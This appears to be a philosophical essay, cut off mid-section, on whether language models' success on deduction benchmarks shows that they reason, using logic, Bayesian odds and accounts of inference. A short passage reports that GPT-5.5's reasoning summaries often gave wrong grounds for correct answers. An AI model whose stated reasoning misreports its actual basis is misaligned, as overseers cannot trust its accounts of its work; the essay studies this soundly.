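# Whether Success on Formal Inference Tasks Shows That Language Models Reason

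## Language models, tests of deduction, and the argument from success to reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous quantities of text and generate text. For several years researchers have tested them on deduction problems, including syllogisms, logic puzzles and mathematical proofs, and the best models now solve most of these problems. Many people conclude that the models reason. Critics reply that a system could give the same answers without reasoning, so the answers alone cannot settle the question. The dispute is partly over facts about the models and partly over the word "reasoning", which philosophers and cognitive scientists define in incompatible ways.

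### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Text enters as numbers, which the layers transform in a way that depends on the weights. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training by adjusting them little by little over a vast number of examples to reduce the network's errors.

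The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(next token | all the tokens before it). In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred runs.

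A base model has been trained only to predict text, often on trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. It continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, and it may respond to a question with another question. To make it useful, a company trains it further on sample requests paired with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its own responses. The result is called a post-trained model.

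A reasoning model has gone through an additional training stage, in which it learns to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The idea came from researchers noticing in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics when the prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model trained to write out its steps unasked, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Every token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so the trace can influence the answer. Millière and Buckner note that the trace lets models solve some problems that a network cannot solve in one pass.

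The name "reasoning model" describes how a model was trained and leaves open whether it reasons. The essay in Quanta Magazine quotes a warning about such names from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers would label the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe the label. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood.

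It is also a mistake to conclude that language models cannot reason because they only predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It overlooks the training that follows next-word prediction, and it treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. One has to examine the trained model to find out what it can do.

### Valid and invalid arguments

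Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. An argument whose conclusion follows in this way is valid, even if its premises are false. In the rule "if it rains, the streets get wet", "it rains" is the antecedent and "the streets get wet" is the consequent. Adding a premise that affirms or denies one of these parts gives four possible arguments, each with a traditional name.

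| Form | Fact added to the rule | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It is raining. | The streets are wet. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The streets are not wet. | It is not raining. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The streets are wet. | It is raining. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | It is not raining. | The streets are not wet. | No |

Modus ponens has the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", modus tollens has the form "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P", and affirming the consequent has the form "if P then Q; Q; therefore P". If a water main bursts on a clear day, the streets are wet and it is still true that they get wet when it rains, but it has not rained. One such case is enough to make affirming the consequent invalid, even though wet streets often do go with rain and give some reason to suspect it. The verdicts in the table stay the same whatever sentences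 replace P and Q, which is why logicians speak of an argument's form.

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each using "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". For example, if all rainy days are days with wet streets, and no days with wet streets are good for roller skating, it follows that no rainy days are good for roller skating. But if the second premise is instead that some days with wet streets are holidays, it does not follow that some rainy days are holidays.

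Logicians do not quite agree on which syllogisms are valid. In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "all unicorns are hairy animals" implies that unicorns exist, but in modern logic it does not. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Syllogistic Probe* that 24 forms of syllogism are valid in traditional logic and only 15 of them in modern logic, because the other nine depend on the assumption that the things under discussion exist. Test designers therefore have to choose a convention before they can mark answers. When Zang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 9,600 syllogisms, all in the 24 traditional forms, its answers scored 100% by the modern key and 62.5%, or 15 out of 24, by the traditional one.

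### A test item and its score

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, used a test typical of the field. Each prompt instructs the model to judge whether a conclusion necessarily follows from the premises and to answer only with 1 for valid or 2 for invalid, and then gives the argument. In one item, the premises are that a desk is pink and that, if the desk is cool, it is pink. The conclusion is that the desk is cool. The right answer is 2, because the argument affirms the consequent.

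A program compares the first character that the model generates with the answer key, and any character other than 1 or 2 counts as an error. The form of the argument determines the right answer, so no human judge has to decide it. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a study of syllogisms, also computes its labels exactly, so it can vary the wording while the correct answer stays fixed. Kean and Boix-Adsera produced 10,720 items by combining 48 subject matters, 14 ways of phrasing the argument and eight argument forms, with real words in half the design and pronounceable nonsense words in the other half. Half the items are valid, so random guessing scores about 50%.

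Such a score records only one character per item, and this can mislead. Zang and colleagues, for example, built a set of syllogisms to find out which logic a model follows, so every form in it is valid by the traditional key. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 100% on the English items by that key, far above GPT-5, and 62.5% by the modern key. Together, these scores mean that it accepted every argument it was given.

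A better balanced test would expose this habit. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) think there is a deeper problem, because models sometimes reach right answers through faulty inferences, and a test that marks only answers gives them full credit. Their benchmark requires models to write, check and repair proofs in a small formal language, and a program inspects the steps. This makes the test harder to pass by luck, but it still tests only what the model writes.

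### How well the models of late 2026 do

The leading models almost never fail on short deduction problems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The models nearly always solved the logical deduction questions, the category in which the human volunteers did worst, though it contains only eight questions. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found near-perfect results for reasoning models on modus ponens, modus tollens and other patterns where textbook logic and common sense agree. Models do worse on longer problems, as Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) found in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, where models had to trace a conclusion back through chains of rules. All eight models were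 close to perfect on the shortest chains, but most fell to about the level of guessing beyond ten steps. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 67% at twenty steps, where guessing scores 50%. OpenAI has released stronger models since. Kelly and colleagues also report that AI has helped make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that a computer has checked the results.

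### The argument from success

The step from these results to the conclusion that models reason is the argument from success. People seldom spell it out. In full it might run like this:

1. Language models give the right answer to nearly every item on tests of deduction.
2. A system that does this on the tests would also do it on new problems of the same kind.
3. A system that gives right answers to old and new problems alike gets them by reasoning.
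4. Therefore, language models reason.

Laid out this way, the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. In ordinary talk, people leave out the middle premises and treat three different claims as one. The accuracy claim is that the model gives right answers. The generalization claim is that it would keep doing so in new cases. The reasoning claim is that it gets the answers by reasoning.

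Accuracy is measured by counting correct answers, and the remaining disputes are about how to count them. Kelly and colleagues show that the method can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in their tests, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. When they gave credit for a question only if a model answered each of four close variants correctly four times, its score fell to 92.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. Most of the wrong answers across their 18 models came from misreading images, so these figures are weak evidence about logic in particular. They do show that a model that can solve a problem may not solve it every time.

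The generalization claim is a prediction that a good score can fail to support. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, collected early examples in the essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model. In one, Horace He, then a student at Cornell, gave GPT-4 programming problems from a public collection. It solved ten out of ten that had appeared before its training data ended and none out of ten that had appeared afterwards, so its accuracy on the older problems did not predict its accuracy on new ones. Much also depends on what counts as "of the same kind" in the second premise. For most of the models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested, success on deductions of four steps was a poor guide to performance on deductions of twenty, though a logician would call these the same kind of problem because the same rule applies each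 time.

The reasoning claim is about what causes the right answers, and it can be false when the other two claims are true. Mitchell's example in Quanta Magazine is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It works on proteins whose structure nobody has measured, using statistical associations that nobody fully understands, and few people would say that it reasons. Behavioural tests have trouble distinguishing such a system from one that reasons. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark that tests several logical skills separately, explicitly leaves open whether even the models that pass all of its tasks are reasoning.

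A model can also give the right answer but state the wrong grounds for it. In the longest problems that Al-Negheimish and colleagues set, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 queries to be unprovable. The researchers had made each one unprovable by altering one necessary fact. The published summaries of the model's reasoning named that fact in only 34 of the 84 cases, and in 21 others they cited provable facts as the reason. A summary may misreport what happened inside the network, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, marking only the final answers would have counted all 84 as successful deductions.

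A system might also reason and still get answers wrong, as a competent person does when tired or careless. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Kelly and colleagues looked at 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models, and in 42 the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

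### Why the cause of the answers matters

One could argue that if a model's answers are right, it doesn't matter how the model produced them. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes roughly this view in Quanta Magazine, where he says it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. This view is quite persuasive in mathematics and programming. A proof checker, for example, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how it was found.

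Mitchell agrees that models such as AlphaFold can be useful without anyone understanding them. But when answers are harder to check, Mitchell argues, one wants "the right answer for the right reason", because the reason is what justifies trust in the next answer. Much everyday deduction is hard to check. Al-Negheimish and colleagues rewrote one of their puzzles as a question of whether a case complies with a policy, which insurers and benefits offices routinely decide. On ordinary claimants, a system that relies on resemblance to past cases may do as well as one that applies the rules. It may fail on an unusual claimant, whom the rule-applying system should handle, and there will be no answer key to reveal the error.

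Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, would drop the word "reasoning" altogether. Linzen says in the same essay that one wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. On this view, the generalization claim matters most in practice. The reasoning claim matters mainly as a reason to believe the generalization claim, especially for problems unlike any that the testers thought to include.

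## The affirming-the-consequent objection and the reply from probability

The argument from success needs its third premise, that a system which gives right answers to old and new problems alike gets them by reasoning. People rarely defend that premise. They usually have grounds only for its converse, that a system which reasons will tend to get the answers right. Someone who infers from the converse and the right answers that the system reasons is affirming the consequent. Whether the model can spot the same fallacy in a test item is a separate question.

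Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, worked out this objection in detail for cognitive computational neuroscience, a field whose researchers use artificial neural networks as models of the human brain. The argument also applies to language models, but in a different form.

### A conditional that runs the wrong way

In one common kind of study, researchers show the same pictures to a neural network and to a person in a brain scanner, and calculate how closely the network's internal activity correlates with the activity in the scans. When the correlation is high, some conclude that the network works the way the brain does. One paper that Guest and Martin quote describes such networks as "a suitable computational basis for visual processing in the brain".

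Guest and Martin rewrite this reasoning in formal logic to see what holds it up. In its general form it runs:

1. If the model correlates with human behavioural or brain data, the model does what humans do.
2. The model correlates with those data.
3. Therefore, the model does what humans do.

This is modus ponens, so it is valid, and its soundness depends on the first line. Guest and Martin think that hardly anyone would defend that line if challenged, because researchers who model the mind generally treat a good fit to data as necessary but not sufficient. They also find no support for it in what scientists know about brains or networks. Correlations are easy to find, and they cite a 2021 paper, written as a warning, in which the activity of neurons in a mouse's brain correlates with the price of a cryptocurrency.

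They would reverse the first premise, so that it says that if the model does what people do, it correlates with the data. This is much easier to believe, since a faithful model of the brain ought to produce brain-like data. But the conclusion no longer follows. A high correlation is now the consequent, so researchers who infer from it that the model does what humans do are affirming the consequent.

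Guest and Martin say only that the field permits the fallacy, and many of the papers they quote are careful. One from 2004 says only that a close match suggests that the model's processes "may provide a good analog" to human ones. Guest and Martin accept that "may" makes the argument probabilistic, though they worry that readers will still take away the stronger conclusion. They also claim both that the field asserts the first premise and that nobody explicitly believes it, which is a little awkward. If researchers do believe it, they are arguing validly from a false premise, and if they believe only the converse, they are arguing invalidly from a true one. Neither argument establishes the conclusion, so it matters little which description is right.

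### Counting successes and excusing failures

Guest and Martin also look at what happens when a network fails to behave like a person. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no human notices, and a network will label the result a gibbon. The same network can match people on ordinary photographs and go badly wrong on these altered ones, which are called adversarial images. This is a counterexample to the first line of the argument and a problem for the view that matching human data shows that a network does what humans do.

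According to Guest and Martin, researchers seldom treat a network's failure as a refutation. They tend to say instead that the network's training differs from a human's and needs adjusting, or that even its mistakes are somehow human-like. So they use the conditional when a network succeeds and drop it when a network fails. Guest and Martin ask why a field that will not apply modus tollens to this conditional should be allowed to apply modus ponens to it.

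Linguists have had a similar dispute about language models. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, rejects a view it attributes to Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman, that successes are more interesting than failures. They are said to be more interesting because one success proves that some neural network can do the task, whereas a failure might be due either to a weakness of all neural networks or to technology that is still immature. The reply objects that this assumes the task can tell a success from a failure, when networks are known to exploit unintended shortcuts.

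Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A single success shows that some network can produce certain answers, and a hundred failures do not show that none can. But success does not outweigh failure in this way when the question is how a particular network produces its answers, which is what the argument from success is about.

### Two clocks

To explain why the first line of the argument fails, Guest and Martin imagine two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and keep the same time, but one contains clockwork and the other a digital chip. Opening one would not show you how the other works, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a fact known as multiple realizability.

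The clocks also show what goes wrong when people argue from analogy. Clockwork and digital clocks both display the time, but it doesn't follow that digital clocks need winding because clockwork ones do. Some arguments of this shape are fine. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. If you know the melting point of one sample of a chemical element, you can safely generalize to the rest of that element, because every sample is the same stuff. You can't do this with a piece of wax, because wax can be a mixture of various things. Arguing from a network's behaviour to its mechanism requires a similar fact, for instance that only one kind of mechanism can produce the behaviour. Nobody has established such a fact for human cognition.

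Multiple realizability can also be used against people who dismiss AI. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as the possibility that more than one kind of physical system could have the psychological states found in humans. If that is possible, then a language model could be built very differently from a brain and still reason. Some philosophers have also concluded that the study of the mind can ignore the mechanisms that produce it, but the same paper argues against this. One can accept that many mechanisms could produce a mind and still learn about minds by examining brains and networks.

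### From brain models to the claim that language models reason

Guest and Martin do not discuss whether language models reason. The closest they come is their discussion of the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. They think the test is useful for engineers who want to build a fluent chatbot, but that anyone who infers from a pass that the machine is a person is affirming the consequent. An article from Radboud University about work by Guest and her colleague Iris van Rooij compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they understood what caused them. The article says that nobody would claim the tables explain the tides, yet some people make that kind of claim for AI models. This comparison is about whether AI models explain human cognition, not whether they reason.

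In *Claims That Large Language Models Achieve Higher Cognitive Functions Are Bogus*, Herbert Roitblat writes that people who credit language models with reasoning and other advanced cognitive processes are affirming the consequent. Their only evidence, according to Roitblat, is that the models pass benchmark tests, and they do not consider how else a model might pass. Roitblat (2025) brings the same charge in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* against claims that AI is close to matching the full range of human problem solving. A model might pass a test by a method that works only on that test or by one that works generally, and the pass alone does not show which.

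Applied to tests of deduction, the inference that Roitblat objects to looks like this:

1. If a language model reasons, it does well on tests of deduction.
2. The model does well on tests of deduction.
3. Therefore, the model reasons.

This is plainly invalid, but it differs from the argument that Guest and Martin criticized. The researchers they criticized compared networks with people and concluded that the networks do what people do. The argument about language models is based on comparing answers with an answer key, and its conclusion is only that the model reasons, which need not mean that it reasons as humans do. How much this difference matters depends on what "reasons" means. Both of the mantelpiece clocks tell the time, although their insides differ. If "reasons" is a description like "tells the time", a model can likewise reason even if its insides differ from ours. If it is more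 like "runs on clockwork", correct answers can't settle whether a model reasons, just as a clock's face can't show what drives it.

Cognitive scientists who work with language models have taken up the point about mechanisms. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) cite Guest and Martin when they warn that two systems may produce similar outputs through different internal computations. (Foundation models include language models.) One of their examples is a study that turned Raven's matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern, into grids of digits. Language models consistently picked the right completion. Shah and colleagues treat such a result from a single model as at most a proof of possibility, and they call a close match with human behaviour necessary but not sufficient for explaining how people think.

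### When affirming the consequent is reasonable

A deductively invalid argument can still give good reasons for its conclusion. Very little of what people believe about the world follows deductively from their evidence. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a typical rash, or a mechanic who diagnoses a dead battery from a silent engine, is reasoning from an effect to a probable cause. Rejecting every such inference would mean rejecting most of medicine and science.

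Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, ask when people are right to affirm the consequent. They trace the problem back to Aristotle, who used the example of rain and wet ground and blamed the mistake on people assuming that a conditional also holds in reverse. Whether the inference is reasonable depends on facts that the conditional leaves out. For example, "if something is an orchid, it is a plant" is true everywhere, but "this is a plant, so it is an orchid" is probably right at an orchid show, where nearly all the plants are orchids, and very likely wrong in a forest. Similarly, if someone is the president of the United States, they were born an American citizen, but learning that a stranger was born an American citizen gives you practically no reason to think they are the president.

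The orchid show helps explain why the argument from success comes so naturally. Psychologists devised many of the tests for people, and a person who does well on them has usually worked the answers out. Roitblat similarly observes that a psychologist who gives a person an intelligence test assumes the person has human intelligence and asks how much, whereas with a machine the question is whether it has any. Making the same inference about language models is like leaving the orchid show and still betting that every plant is an orchid. The inference might still be good, but someone has to check how else a model could get the answers right.

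Godden and Zenker still call affirming the consequent a fallacy, though they accept that it often leads to true conclusions and that nearly all arguments leave premises unstated. They object that the premise left unstated in this pattern is usually the very thing in dispute. By contrast, the argument that Socrates is mortal because he is a man omits only the premise that men are mortal, which everybody accepts. In the argument about language models, the missing premise is that systems that do not reason would seldom do well on the tests, which the critics deny.

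The argument becomes valid if we suppose the speaker also meant to include the premise "only systems that reason do well on the tests", which is in effect the third premise of the argument from success. But Stone, a philosopher whom Godden and Zenker discuss, pointed out that a repair like this gains nothing, because any evidence that would have undermined the invalid argument now undermines the added premise. For example, a program that passes the tests without reasoning is a counterexample to the original inference and also makes the new premise false.

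The same facts can make the invalid form the better habit. The philosopher Pruss imagines someone who believes many false conditionals whose converses are true. That person would reach the truth more often by affirming the consequent than by using modus ponens. Modus ponens is still valid, but whether it serves someone better depends on which premises they accept.

### Pólya's pattern

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya described a defensible version of the inference, which he called the fundamental inductive pattern: A implies B; B is true; therefore A is more credible. The conclusion is only that there is now more reason to believe A, not that A is true, as in the fallacy.

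Pólya thought that even mathematicians work this way before they have a proof. One of his examples, which *Is it plausible* (2023) retells, is about the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, who was interested in a conjecture that every number in the series 11, 19, 27, 35 and so on is a square plus twice a prime, as 11 is 1 + 2 × 5. Euler could not prove it, but he showed that if it was true, every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). He already believed this second statement, although nobody had published a proof, and he took the connection as a reason to believe the conjecture.

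Pólya's pattern needs a correction, which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau give in the Bayesian Spectacles post *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* A true prediction supports a hypothesis only if the prediction was less likely to come true if the hypothesis was false. For example, trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every fifteen minutes on Mondays, and they are running every fifteen minutes today. By Pólya's pattern, it is now more credible that today is Monday. But if the trains run that often every day, their frequency today is no evidence that it is Monday.

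### How much a success is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Its odds form is the most convenient here:

P(reasons | success) / P(does not reason | success) = [P(reasons) / P(does not reason)] × [P(success | reasons) / P(success | does not reason)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(success | reasons) is the probability that a system does well on the test given that it reasons. In words, the posterior odds (those one should hold after seeing the result) equal the prior odds (those one held before) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The formula comes from writing Bayes' theorem once for "reasons" and once for "does not reason", then dividing the first by the second,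 which cancels the overall probability of success.

Suppose that before seeing any results you give a 20% probability to the claim that a certain model reasons, so the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that a model that reasons would do well on the test with probability 0.9, since it could still make mistakes, and that a model that does not reason would do well with probability 0.6, perhaps because the test is easy to pass by other means. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the model does well, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the posterior probability is 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%, a small increase from 20%.

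Suppose instead that the test is so well designed that a model that does not reason would do well with probability only 0.05, and the other numbers stay the same. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, the posterior odds are 4.5, and the posterior probability is 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%. The model's performance is the same as before, and the probability is higher only because a model that does not reason is less likely to match it.

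In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 200 reason and 800 do not. On the easier test, 180 of the reasoners and 480 of the others pass, so 180 of the 660 systems that pass are reasoners. On the better test, 180 reasoners and 40 others pass, so 180 of the 220 that pass are reasoners.

The starting point matters too, as the table shows.

| Probability before the test | After a success with ratio 1.5 | After a success with ratio 18 |
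|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 27% | 82% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |

Two of Roitblat's complaints fit this scheme rather well. Roitblat says that there is no prior reason to think that computers have human-like intelligence, so it would take strong evidence to show that they do. This amounts to assigning a low starting probability. The complaint that nobody asks how else a model might pass is about the probability of passing without reasoning, the 0.6 or the 0.05. But Roitblat overreaches in saying that one cannot infer how a problem was solved from the fact that it was solved. Although one cannot deduce it, a success with a ratio of 18 is a good deal of evidence, and someone who starts at 20% and doesn't raise that estimate after seeing it is also making a mistake.

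If no system could pass without reasoning, the ratio's denominator is zero and a pass makes it certain that the system reasons. Affirming the consequent then gives the same result as a valid argument. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Godden and Zenker discuss, regards the fallacy as a quick and dirty version of Bayes' theorem, used by people who assume that there are no false positives or too few to matter. Godden and Zenker agree, but add that people should check this assumption when the conclusion matters. At the other extreme, the ratio is 1, as with the Hilversum trains, and a pass gives no evidence about whether the system reasons.

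The formula also puts Guest and Martin's complaint about excused failures into numbers. On the easier test, a model that reasons fails with probability 0.1 and one that does not reason fails with probability 0.4, so a failure has a ratio of 0.25 and should lower the 20% to about 6%. Anyone who would have gone up to 27% after a success cannot stay at 20% after a failure. Some excuses for a failure are legitimate. For example, the odd format might easily trip up a model that reasons. But then the 0.9 was too high, and successes must count for less too. If it should have been 0.7, the ratio for a success drops from 1.5 to about 1.2, and a success raises the 20% only to about 23%.

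### Why a thousand more items may add little

Tests of deduction often have thousands of items, but each right answer should not automatically count as independent evidence that the model reasons. If the answers were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, ten right answers would multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise a probability of 20% to about 94%. After a thousand, the probability would be almost 100%.

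This calculation assumes that the items are independent, so that getting the first nine right without reasoning makes a model no more likely to get the tenth right. That holds for a model that guesses, but not for one with a method that works on the whole test. Suppose that each of the 480 systems that passed the easier test without reasoning relied on a surface feature of the items that goes with the right answer. If they are given a thousand more items with the same feature, all 480 will pass again, and so will the 180 reasoners if they stay as accurate. The proportion of reasoners among the systems that pass therefore stays at 180 out of 660, or 27%.

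Adding items to a test soon rules out luck, since a model that guesses has about one chance in a million of getting all twenty yes-or-no items right on a twenty-item test. A longer test also measures accuracy more precisely and is more likely to reveal occasional mistakes. But it can't distinguish reasoning from a rival explanation that also predicts success on every item.

That requires an item on which the rival explanation predicts failure. Suppose the next test removes the surface feature, and only 24 of the 480 shortcut users pass, against 162 of the 180 reasoners. Reasoners now make up 162 of the 186 systems left, or about 87%, a share that a thousand items of the old kind could not have produced. Pólya likewise held that, in mathematics, verifying a new consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture only a little more credible if the consequence closely resembles those already verified,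 and much more credible if it is very different.

So the size of a benchmark is a poor guide to its worth as evidence that a model reasons. The varied wording of Kean and Boix-Adsera's items, for example, is valuable because it makes the test hard to pass by picking up on particular words. But the items use only eight argument forms, and a model that had somehow learned the right verdict for each form could pass the whole set. Shah and colleagues similarly advise cognitive scientists to look for tests on which competing theories make different predictions, and to care about the pattern of successes and failures as much as the overall score.

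### Guest and Martin's answer

Guest and Martin anticipated the reply from probability. In a footnote, they say that they do not advocate applying deductive rules to inductive problems, and that they put the arguments into deductive form because that is how they read them in the literature. They add that probabilistic inference is "subject to the same constraints", since attaching a probability to the premises does not help if the premises could not be true.

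Part of this is right and important. Writing "probably" in front of a conclusion does not create evidence for it. The 0.05 in the example above made the success look impressive, and I could have chosen it just for that effect. Such a number has to be based on facts about what systems that do not reason can do, just as generalizing from one sample of an element to the rest depends on a fact about elements.

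If Guest and Martin mean that multiple realizability rules out all probabilistic support, however, they go too far. Bayes' theorem uses the conditional they accept, "if the model does what people do, it correlates with the data", to set the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and does not need the one they reject. Multiple realizability makes the denominator, P(success | does not reason), greater than zero, but not necessarily high. Clockwork and digital chips both keep good time, but most other collections of gears and chips do not, so a box that keeps good time for a year is very probably a clock of some sort.

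They may not mean this. They say that researchers can collect data to support a model as well as to test it, and they recommend abduction, or inference to the best explanation, while noting that it has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. But they say abduction works only if researchers have a selection of good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that neuroscience doesn't have one yet. A Bayesian can share this worry about evidence, because if the true explanation for a model's success is missing from the list, the best explanation on the list may be a poor one, and a likelihood ratio calculated from the list will be wrong too.

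### What is left, and where the probabilities come from

The objection shows that no score on a test of deduction, however high, proves that a model reasons. Adding the missing premise would make the argument valid, but we would still need to know whether that premise is true. The objection does not support the claim that language models do not reason, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Guest and Martin acknowledge this for their own case when they say that a model might turn out to be exactly like human cognition. Success is still evidence that a model reasons, and its strength depends on the test.

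It is hard to say how strong this evidence is. People often have a rough idea of how well a reasoner would do, but far fewer know how well a system that does not reason would do, because "does not reason" covers every other way of getting right answers, including ones that nobody has thought of. A base model, for instance, might get an item right only because the right answer was also the most likely continuation, and Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, stress how different predicting text is from being correct. Estimating the probability of success without reasoning would require listing such possibilities and weighing them, and critics and enthusiasts weigh them very differently. For this reason alone, two people who agree about every result, and who both start with a 20% probability that a model reasons, can end up at 27% and 82%.

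Experiments can help estimate how likely a system is to succeed without reasoning. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing large models with much simpler ones, such as programs that predict each word from the few words before it. If a program that nobody thinks can reason does well on a test, that likelihood must be fairly high. If the program does badly, that is some evidence that the likelihood is low, but it shows only that one simple method fails, and a language model has had far more text and computation with which to find a better one. We can also calculate how low the likelihood must be for a success to be convincing. If you start with a 20% probability that a model reasons, and a reasoner would succeed 90% of the time, a success raises that probability above 50% only if systems that do not reason would succeed less than 22.5% of the time. Someone who thinks a particular test is harder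 than that to pass without reasoning can say so, and others can try to build a system that proves them wrong.

Even if everyone knew exactly how each system worked, some disagreement would remain about which ones reason. Of the 480 supposed non-reasoners among the 660 systems that passed the easier test, 300 might be using a rule that they learned from examples and that works for every argument of a given form. A strict critic might say that matching arguments to learned forms is not reasoning. A logician might reply that students do the same thing in a first logic course. Counting those 300 as reasoners would raise the share of reasoners among the systems that passed from 27% to about 73% (480 of 660).

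## What counts as reasoning, and how the definition affects the verdict

The critic and the logician agree on all the facts about those 300 systems and disagree only about whether applying a learned rule is reasoning. Only a thinker with beliefs can reason under the strictest definition that philosophers have defended, while some animals can under the most generous. Most of the philosophers write about inference, meaning the step from premises to a conclusion.

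### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) starts with someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. This person knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian asks what makes this an inference and not just three thoughts in a row.

Reasoning requires more than earlier thoughts causing the last one. In a case that Boghossian borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, which leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the second, but he did not infer the second from the first. Even a more direct causal link would not be enough. A habitually depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" might regularly trigger the thought that there is so much suffering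 in the world, without being a premise for it.

Boghossian takes the missing requirement from the logician Gottlob Frege. People infer a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. Boghossian calls this the Taking Condition. It fits the idea that reasoning is something people do to work out what their beliefs support. It also explains why a mathematician would be upset to learn that an argument is strong but not valid, while a scientist need not be. The mathematician took the premises to guarantee the conclusion, and the scientist took them only to make it likely.

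Another argument for the condition concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, in a very long proof. Boghossian imagines someone who claims to infer the theorem directly from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, with no steps in between and no knowledge of the proof. The leap would preserve truth, since the axioms and the theorem are both true. But it seems to be no inference at all, and the Taking Condition explains why. No ordinary person could take the axioms to support the theorem without going through a proof. (Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who found many more facts about numbers obvious than the rest of us do.)

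This example weakens the argument from success. If Boghossian is right, a system could go from true premises to true conclusions every time without making an inference. Critics can also use the condition to argue quickly that language models don't reason. As Millière and Buckner point out, if language models have no beliefs or intentions, then on an account like this one they cannot reason, however well they do on tests.

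### The case against the Taking Condition

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion from treating them as supporting it. Taking requires the thinker to represent the support somehow, for instance by believing that it exists. Treating requires only doing something that would be appropriate if the premises did support the conclusion. McHugh and Way accept that everyone who infers treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, but deny that everyone who infers takes them to support it.

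Critics first object that the taking condition is too demanding. If taking premises to support a conclusion means believing that they do, then a reasoner needs the concept of a reason, or of one thing following from another. Boghossian recognized this difficulty and gave the example of a boy playing hide-and-seek. The boy thinks that his friend would not have left his bicycle against the tree if he were hiding behind it, so the friend must be behind the hedge. The boy seems to be reasoning, but he may never have thought about premises and conclusions.

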